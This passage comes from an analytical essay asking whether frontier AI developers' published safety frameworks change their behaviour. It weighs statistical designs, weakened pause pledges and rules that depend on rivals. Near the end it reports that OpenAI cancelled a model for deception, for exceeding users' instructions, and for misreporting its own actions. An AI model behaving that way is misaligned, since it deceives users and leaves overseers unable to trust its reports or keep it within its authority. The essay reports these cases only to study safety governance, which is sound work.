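| Current Harms | D+ to F | D to D | D to D+ |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ to D+ | F to D- | F to F |
| Existential Safety | F to F | F to F | F to F |
| Governance and Accountability | C- to D | D+ to D | D+ to D |
| Information Sharing | C+ to C | D to C- | F to C- |

The design does prevent the mistake of crediting a framework for an improvement that developers without one also made. xAI's Risk Assessment grade rose from F to D after it adopted a framework, but DeepSeek made the same improvement without one, and Z.ai did slightly better.

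The negative result is no more believable, partly because the Index changed between the editions. The Institute dropped two robustness tests, including one by Cisco that measured how easily automated attacks could jailbreak a model. In the summer it had urged DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability", so dropping that test probably helped DeepSeek. Two reviewers joined the original six. The Institute also began explaining Chinese regulation to the reviewers, because it was concerned they might judge Chinese companies by American and British assumptions.

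Subtracting the Chinese companies' change in score from xAI's would cancel out any change that raised every company's score equally. But an explanation of Chinese law can raise only the Chinese companies' scores, and their gain would then lower the estimated effect of xAI's framework.

Some of the rise may be real. The Institute credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, and noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about severe risks. The three indicators it added to Information Sharing should, if anything, have favoured xAI over DeepSeek, because one gave credit for signing the Seoul commitments and another for signing the EU's Code.

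xAI's own fall has a different cause. The reviewers finished the summer grades in early July 2025, just before the release of Grok 4 without a safety report and the scandal over its praise of Hitler. Those events probably lowered xAI's later grades and also helped to prompt the framework. When a company adopts a policy because it is in trouble, its trouble will look like a result of the policy.

August also doesn't divide xAI's history cleanly into periods before and after it had a framework. The company had already published a draft, and its Safety Frameworks grade was D+ both before and after the final version. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), xAI said it expected the draft to apply to "future models not currently in development", which may well have excluded Grok 4. The Winter edition still graded xAI on Grok 4, which came out a month before the final framework, so the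 "after" score mostly describes a model that xAI built before adopting that framework.

Even without these problems, one adopter gives very little evidence. Of the seven companies that appear in both editions, xAI had the worst change. But if the framework made no difference and each company was equally likely to come last, xAI would still come last one time in seven.

Another repeated index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, might not help because it also changed its indicators between editions. The center's staff gathered the 2025 information for six companies, including Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, because those companies did not submit a report.

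### Building a comparison company

If no single non-adopter resembles xAI, a researcher can try to construct a comparison from several. Synthetic control takes a weighted average of non-adopters, using non-negative weights that add up to 100% and are chosen so that the average matches xAI's record before it adopted a framework. The average's later record is then used to estimate what xAI's record would have been without the framework. This method does not assume that any one company would have followed the same path as xAI, but it does assume that the average would have continued to match xAI if xAI had not adopted a framework.

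The method fails at the first step for xAI. Its summer 2025 score was 1.23, while Z.ai scored 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. No average of those two scores can exceed 0.62. Reaching 1.23 would take weights of 344% on Z.ai and -244% on DeepSeek, which is the kind of extrapolation the method is designed to prevent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher still, so matching them would take even more extrapolation.

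DeepSeek's adoption of a framework in December 2026 is a more promising case. Alibaba and Z.ai work under the same Chinese laws, had similar scores and still have no frameworks. Researchers can test the method on DeepSeek now, before its policy can have had any effect. A mixture of 29% Z.ai and 71% Alibaba matches DeepSeek's winter 2025 score of 1.02. In summer 2026, the same mixture scored 0.87, but DeepSeek scored 0.47.

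DeepSeek had no framework in either edition, so the true effect was zero, but the method estimated -0.40. A real effect would have to be considerably larger than that to stand out. DeepSeek's score had also risen by 0.65 and then fallen by 0.55 with no change in its framework status. If its grade improves by half a point in 2027, that alone will be poor evidence that its new policy works.

More editions before adoption would have helped, because a mixture that matches a company over ten periods is less likely to match by luck than one that matches over two or three. DeepSeek has three scores from before its adoption, and Alibaba has only two.

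### Do fuller frameworks go with better practice?

Another option is to compare only the companies that have adopted frameworks, which avoids comparing American companies with Chinese ones. If frameworks change behaviour, a full framework should presumably change it more than a thin one.

SaferAI's scores provide a measure of fullness. The best match in time is the Winter 2025 edition of the Index, because several adopters later revised their frameworks. SaferAI ranks the five adopters in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. The Index has Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. With $d$ as the difference between a company's two ranks and $n$ as the number of companies,

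$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6(0+0+4+1+1)}{5\times 24}=0.7$$

Fuller frameworks tend to go with better practice, though a random order would agree at least this well 14 times in 120 (12%). Part of the agreement could be circular because the Index also grades frameworks, but removing the domain that grades them doesn't change the order.

Among developers with safety frameworks, a correlation between detailed policies and thorough testing is weak evidence that the policies caused the testing, because a strong safety culture could produce both. Studying only adopters doesn't remove this confounder, since safety culture can still vary among them.

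#### Comparing promises within one company

A better design compares different promises made by the same company, because the company's general culture is the same for all of them. xAI's framework of December 2025 set a strict limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions and a loose limit of 50% on lying. It set no numerical limit on how often attackers could hijack its models, although it promised to keep improving the models' resistance.

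The dashboard results for Grok 4.3 fit that order surprisingly well. It was second best of the eight models on hazardous virology and scored 48.3 on lying, just inside the limit. It scored 90.1 on the test of whether attackers can turn an AI agent against its instructions, about as bad as DeepSeek and Mistral at 90.9.

This is some of the better public evidence that the content of a framework matters, but it has weaknesses. It rests on three results from one model. The dashboard's virology questions are not the ones xAI's limit applied to. xAI may also have chosen limits that its models already met, as it did with lying, in which case the models' behaviour shaped the limits.

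Researchers could also compare a company before and after it changes its framework. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, and its Index score hardly moved, from 2.67 to 2.66. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened theirs, according to the Institute, which leaves few companies for comparison. A weaker pledge to pause may also have no visible effect until a company has a reason to pause.

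### How strong would culture have to be?

Sensitivity analysis accepts that culture may bias the comparison and asks how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. On the summer 2026 Index, selection bias of 1.15 points would erase the whole gap between adopters and non-adopters. To judge whether that is plausible, suppose that each company either has a strong safety culture or does not. Let $\gamma$ be the number of points that a strong culture adds to a company's score, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of adopters and non-adopters that have one. Then

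$$\text{selection bias}=\gamma\,(p_1-p_0)$$

| Adopters with a strong culture | Non-adopters with one | Points culture must add to erase the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1.15 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1.43 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 2.08 |

Differences among the five adopters suggest how large the effect of culture could be, since all of them have frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score an average of 1.33 points higher than Meta and xAI. If that difference came entirely from culture, and only those three companies had a strong one, culture would explain 0.80 points of the gap between companies with and without frameworks. Frameworks could still account for the remaining 0.35. To explain the whole gap, the culture effect would have to be 1.91 points, almost as large as the 2.01-point difference between Anthropic and xAI.

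That makes it hard to attribute the entire gap to culture, if culture is the only confounder. But capability, money and national law could easily account for the remaining 0.35.

The statistical evidence is more fragile. Under random labels, a gap at least as large as the real one appears in 3 of 126 groupings, or 2.4%. All three of those groupings put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the adopters. Suppose these four had higher odds of adopting from the start, by a factor of $\Gamma$, because they were more careful companies. The chance of seeing such a gap when frameworks do nothing then becomes

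$$\frac{3\Gamma^4}{5\Gamma^4+40\Gamma^3+60\Gamma^2+20\Gamma+1}$$

Each grouping gets a weight of $\Gamma^k$, where $k$ is how many of the four companies it includes, and the denominator is the sum of all 126 weights. The p-value is 2.4% when $\Gamma=1$ and 7.0% when $\Gamma=2$, and it passes the conventional 5% limit at about $\Gamma=1.6$. If careful companies had at least twice the odds of adopting a framework, the gap is therefore not statistically significant evidence that frameworks work.

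#### What follows without a model of culture

Worst-case bounds require no assumption about culture. They fill in every unobserved score with the lowest and then the highest possible value. Index scores run from 0 to 4.3, so the average effect of a framework across all nine companies could be anywhere from -1.68 to 2.62. This range is always 4.3 points wide and includes zero, however good the observed data are.

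Two further assumptions narrow the range of possible effects. If frameworks never make a company less safe, the effect can't be below zero. If the adopters would have behaved at least as well as the non-adopters even without frameworks, the effect on them can't exceed the observed gap. Under both assumptions, the effect on adopters is between 0 and 1.15 points. For Meta and xAI alone, the same assumptions give an effect between 0 and 0.35.

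Under these two assumptions, the 1.15-point gap is an upper limit on the average effect of frameworks on the companies that adopted them. Many people on both sides of the argument would accept both assumptions, but either could be wrong. A framework might make a company complacent or take staff away from more useful work, and commercial pressure might have driven less careful companies to adopt one.

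Nine companies allow these calculations, but they are too few for a statistical adjustment for culture, capability, country and openness all at once.

### Pushes from outside

Some companies adopt because something outside them pushes them to. If the push reached companies regardless of their culture, comparing those it reached with those it missed would come close to a lottery. Not every company that receives a push adopts, so the calculation divides the difference in conduct by the difference in adoption:

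$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{average conduct of pushed companies}-\text{average conduct of the others}}{\text{share of pushed companies adopting}-\text{share of the others adopting}}$$

Economists call such a push an instrument. It must be as good as random, change whether developers adopt a framework, and affect their conduct only through that adoption.

The Seoul commitments came at the right time. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) listed twelve developers with published policies in its March 2025 edition and the same twelve in December. No new companies joined between the February deadline and the end of the year.

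Seven of the nine companies in the summer 2026 Index had signed at Seoul, and five of those seven were adopters. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had no framework when the Institute gathered its evidence. The signers averaged 1.45 and the non-signers 0.67, so the formula gives 0.78 divided by 5/7, or 1.09. The result is unsurprisingly close to the raw gap, because the signers include the three companies that already had frameworks.

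Removing those three is more informative. Of the remaining signers, Meta and xAI adopted safety frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai did not. These four average 0.80, and the estimated effect falls to 0.25 points. But the estimate depends heavily on which non-signer is used for comparison. It is 0.65 with DeepSeek alone and -0.15 with Alibaba alone.

Companies chose whether to sign the Seoul pledge, and those that signed may already have been more careful or more worried about their reputations. Signing can also affect conduct directly, apart from any framework, because the pledge included promises about developing and deploying models as well as about publishing a framework. Signing also counts toward a company's score in the Index, so it raises the measured outcome even if the company's conduct stays the same.

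#### A line drawn by size

A regression discontinuity design could use California's SB 53, which requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework. It would compare developers slightly above the law's size limits with those slightly below. Their cultures should be similar if they are close enough in size, so a sudden difference in conduct at the limits could be an effect of the law.

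The design requires many companies near the threshold, but the leading American developers are far from it. The law must also change which companies have a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published theirs by August 2025, before the law passed, so it did not change whether any of them had one. The denominator of the formula is therefore zero for these companies, and no estimate is possible.

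Smaller developers might eventually provide a comparison as they grow towards the law's limits. However, they could delay growth or arrange their business to stay below the limits, and the most careful developers would have the least reason to do so. The law also requires summaries of risk assessments, so published testing could jump at the limits because of that duty, even if the frameworks had no effect. A legislature could learn more by randomly choosing which newly covered developers must publish a framework first, while imposing every other duty on all of them at once.

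### The records that would help most

Most of these designs fail because Index scores are based on outside assessments, which were made only a few times and mostly after companies had adopted safety frameworks. Companies' internal records could fill in much of the missing data.

The most useful evidence would be dated records of tests from before a company adopted its framework, including tests it never published. For example, xAI's original test files for Grok 4 would show whether the August model card reported new work or work xAI had already done but not published. With such records, a difference-in-differences study could also compare better measures than a reviewer's grade, such as the number of days a company spent testing each model or how many outside experts it used.

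Records of individual decisions could show whether a framework changed behaviour. Suppose a manager turned down a request for more security staff in March, the company adopted a framework in June, and the manager approved the same request in July because the framework required it. That would be strong evidence that the policy had an effect. If the manager had approved the request in March, the framework probably described something the company already intended to do. To be convincing, the records would need to include the original plan and the reasons people gave at the time, because people explaining a decision afterwards can credit whichever cause sounds best.

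Internal test results would also let researchers compare models just below and just above a company's own threshold. A company's culture is unlikely to change between one model and the next, so if delays and extra safeguards suddenly become more common above the threshold, the rule is probably the cause. xAI provides one crude public example, having released both Grok 4, which was within its limit on lying, and Grok Code Fast 1, which was over it. Two models can't settle much, but a large developer tests many versions it never releases, and some must fall close to a limit.

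Dated drafts of the frameworks also matter, because a threshold that a company set after seeing a model's score can't have influenced that model. Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs and reasons for each revision, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened promise.

Companies have reasons to keep these records private, including security and the risk of lawsuits, so they are more likely to share them with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement than to publish them. The auditor would need the same records from non-adopters, starting before those companies adopt a framework. DeepSeek's files from the months before 3 December 2026 are especially valuable because they would show what the company tested, what it decided not to test and who could stop a release when it had no published policy to follow.

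## If safety-minded firms adopt frameworks, can the frameworks still matter?

The research designs so far treat culture and policy as competing explanations, so any part of the gap attributed to culture can't also be attributed to the framework. This makes sense if a careful firm would behave the same way with or without a framework. But managers who care about safety may write a framework because they can't get the testing done otherwise, in which case culture affects testing through the framework and both are part of the same explanation.

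### Three accounts of what a framework does

One account treats a framework as a record of what the firm already does or would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues leaned toward this view of the White House commitments, suspecting that the best-scoring companies' practices had already fit the pledge.

On the binding account, a framework matters later, when caution would mean giving up a great deal of money from a release. The usual comparison is with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. GovAI defends a mild version of this account. It thinks Anthropic's pledge to pause raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators.

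On the routine account, a framework turns a general concern about safety into somebody's job. Holden Karnofsky, the main defender of this account, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how this worked at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer meets regularly with people from many departments. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, it also published a report explaining why it believed they met its standard. Since then, staff discussing changes to the filters have often pointed out that they would have to explain them in the next update. Karnofsky thinks the pressure comes mostly from everyone knowing that the company's leaders have publicly backed a goal, and less from any threat to stop training.

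If the routine account is right, a researcher can subtract too much when removing the influence of culture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four kinds of firm score as follows for safe conduct:

| | Weak safety culture | Strong safety culture |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 2 | 5 |
| Framework | 2 | 7 |

Suppose a careful firm with a framework scores 5 points higher than a careless firm without one. Without its framework, the careful firm would lose 2 points. Without its culture, it would lose all 5, because a framework does nothing at a careless firm. The losses add up to more than 5 because 2 of the points require both the culture and the framework. A researcher who credits culture with all 5 points would conclude that the framework contributed nothing, although it added 2. The right comparison is between careful firms with frameworks and careful firms without them.

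All three accounts predict that firms will keep cheap promises. They disagree about expensive ones.

| Account | What should happen when a promise becomes costly |
|---|---|
| Record | The firm does what it would have done anyway and rewrites the document to match |
| Binding | The firm keeps the promise and visibly pays for it |
| Routine | The firm keeps promises that its staff can work towards and neglects those that nobody knows how to meet |

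### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to call its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors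 were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that the policy would then require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities.

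He doesn't think the company gave in to this pressure. Still, the pressure is a serious problem for the binding account, because a firm can escape its commitments by interpreting its test results generously. Outsiders would find that much harder to detect than a broken promise.

Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone would take on all the disadvantages of pausing and might not persuade anyone else to act.

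The loss of the pledge counts heavily against the binding account, though the old policy slowed the company down. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. An earlier revision seems to have met less resistance. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it activated the ASL-3 protections the same month. Its reasoning was plausible, since the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and few employees were capable of such a theft. But the company lowered a requirement just as it came due, as the record account predicts.

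The routine account better explains what Anthropic kept. The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, despite the cost and trouble of running the filters. Karnofsky writes that the work on ASL-3 had urgency and focus, but that both disappeared when the company turned to the next level. Staff could then either pursue long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirements didn't apply soon. The company and its policy were the same in both cases, so culture doesn't explain the difference well. If Karnofsky is right, the policy produced focused work only when its target was achievable, but he is a single source who is well placed to know and has a stake in the question.

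In line with this diagnosis, Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and grades itself on. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when chasing a personal best than when chasing a world record. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also have committed to minimum staffing or spending for these goals. On the routine account, that would be more valuable than a promise to pause, because it would protect the people who do the work.

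### Retreats at the other adopters

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, so four of the five adopters in the Index have retreated. The reviewers found that some of the four had cited competitors. The fifth adopter, xAI, had no conditions for halting development.

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is harsher than Anthropic's text supports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its model's risk with that of other models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This is a real check, but a much weaker one than a promise to stop. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory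 Group. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

A developer can also avoid keeping a demanding promise without rewriting it. Gallagher, drawing on The Midas Project's monitoring of corporate safety policies, describes one such case from February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

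The other case was Google's Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. An update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities", but Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which suggests people had already been using the new model through Deep Think.

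Google may have done the required testing but failed to publish it. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence against the view that frameworks bind companies, because OpenAI settled a dispute about its own rule in its own favour. xAI went further and released a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on lying. None of these promises appears to have delayed a release.

### Promises that depend on rivals

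Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor is less careful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that at least six developers explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's clause is among the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Microsoft and Amazon say only that they consider what a model adds to tools already available.

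These clauses became broader over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the company extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk. Google DeepMind added a clause about competitors in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April.

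The reasoning behind them is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, refusing it on another does little good. Williams and colleagues argue that this holds only under conditions a developer can rarely verify. The developer has to know that the rival's model is as capable, but Anthropic had trouble establishing whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. The developer also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but companies keep some of their safeguards secret.

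Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards could increase the total risk. A terrorist might not know about the less protected model, might find it difficult to run, or might get more from using two models together. For accidents such as harmful medical advice, the danger grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds to it. Williams and colleagues also point out that the argument would sound strange in other industries, for example if an airline asked its regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

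Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose six developers each relax their safeguards once, and each change raises the total risk by 5%. Each developer can call its own contribution minor, but the total risk has risen by 34%, since $1.05^6 \approx 1.34$. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. Safeguards fall faster in a race to the bottom, where one company's defection leads many others to lower theirs at once.

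Such a clause writes a spillover from non-adopters to adopters into the policy itself. If a non-adopter releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, adopters may lower theirs, and the gap between the groups will shrink. The clauses also give legislators a reason to regulate careless developers that a simple comparison of the groups would not reveal. Forcing a careless developer to improve its safeguards would take away careful developers' excuse for weakening theirs.

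Anthropic's 2026 policy begins with weaker promises that the company will strengthen in certain situations, whereas its old policy began with strong safeguards that it might lower. Two of these situations involve "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong safety case, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match their protections, delaying until it can.

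Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping the pause. The promises therefore cover the cases in which caution would disadvantage Anthropic least.

### Do firms drop whatever becomes inconvenient?

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would "easily" discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient. As Gallagher summarises their argument, training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and the investors and computing companies that pay for it will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that sincerely cares about safety needs their money to stay at the frontier, so it is pressed to act like any other profit-maximising business.

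The pause pledges fit this prediction very well. Karnofsky agrees with much of it, writing that he doesn't believe any leading company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

The best reply is that a framework can be useful before a company discards part of it. Karnofsky says the original aim never required ironclad promises, only that companies would find it embarrassing to miss a standard they had publicly associated with safe development. If he is right about Anthropic's filters, the old policy led the company to build a protection that it still maintains after dropping its pledge to pause. Hermle and Leicht could then be wrong to infer that the pledges achieved nothing, even if they are right about how pledges end.

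Defenders of the prediction can answer that Anthropic kept the filters because they cost far less than a pause. This is a fair point, and it suggests that a framework can lead a company to do moderately expensive safety work but should not be relied on to stop it from building a model.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 tests where that limit lies. OpenAI said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks, six months after Karnofsky's forecast. The pause was short, and the threshold finding was only part of the reason for it, but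 OpenAI still accepted more inconvenience than one would expect from a simple version of Hermle and Leicht's argument. Investors also dislike security disasters, so the profit motive doesn't always push firms to be less cautious.

A report from the same summer may count against the routine account. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI took some of its most expensive precautions just after breaking up a group that its framework relied on. That would be hard to explain if frameworks work because of dedicated staff, unless the same people continued the work elsewhere.

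Hermle and Leicht's claim was about frameworks "on their own", so it does not rule out that frameworks could matter if a government or a wider agreement enforced them. The companies increasingly say they want something like this. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. GovAI observes that Anthropic's advocacy for stronger rules seems to fall short of what its reasoning requires.

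### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This decision is the clearest case of an adopter giving up a valuable product for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authority and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

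The decision probably came from standards outside OpenAI's framework. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that Jain said the model fell short of "the company's standards", which is broader than a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, but Jain's complaints were about how this one behaved.

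On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the original Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the framework's highest threshold. It was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards, but then cancelled its successor for deception and overstepping.

The written rules seem to have lagged behind the practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed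 alignment testing and close monitoring as part of how it uses models internally. The conduct came before the document, which favours the record account.

The framework could still have contributed indirectly to the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably about as good at hacking as its predecessor, and if so, it also needed the safeguards for a Critical model. Those safeguards include alignment and monitoring, and a model that misreports its own actions is harder to monitor. Astra could therefore have failed the framework's requirements because of its behaviour, even though no threshold measures deception. Under the framework, OpenAI had also had almost three years of practice at testing models before release and acting on the results. If that practice made the cancellation possible, attributing the decision entirely to "company standards" would again understate the framework's effect.

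Commercial motives are another possible explanation. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and OpenAI had already spent the summer dealing with the consequences of misbehaving agents.

### Restraint without a framework

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra would be much better evidence for frameworks if developers without frameworks released models like it. The nearest comparisons from such developers are Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights and Moonshot's filtering of cyber data from a model's training. Neither company cancelled a release, and there appears to be no public case of a developer without a framework cancelling a finished flagship model because it was unsafe.

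That absence is weak evidence. The non-adopters have had less capable models, so they have had fewer reasons to cancel one, and a company that quietly abandons a model may leave no public record. A researcher would need to know the share of worrying models that each group holds back, but outsiders don't know how many worrying models there were or how many the companies dropped.

In February 2019, more than four years before it had a framework, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November. OpenAI could evidently hold back a model for months without a written policy, which supports those who credit its culture. But GPT-2 was a research model with no paying customers waiting for it, so withholding it cost OpenAI far less than cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did. No developer without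 a framework has publicly faced a decision as expensive as the Astra cancellation.
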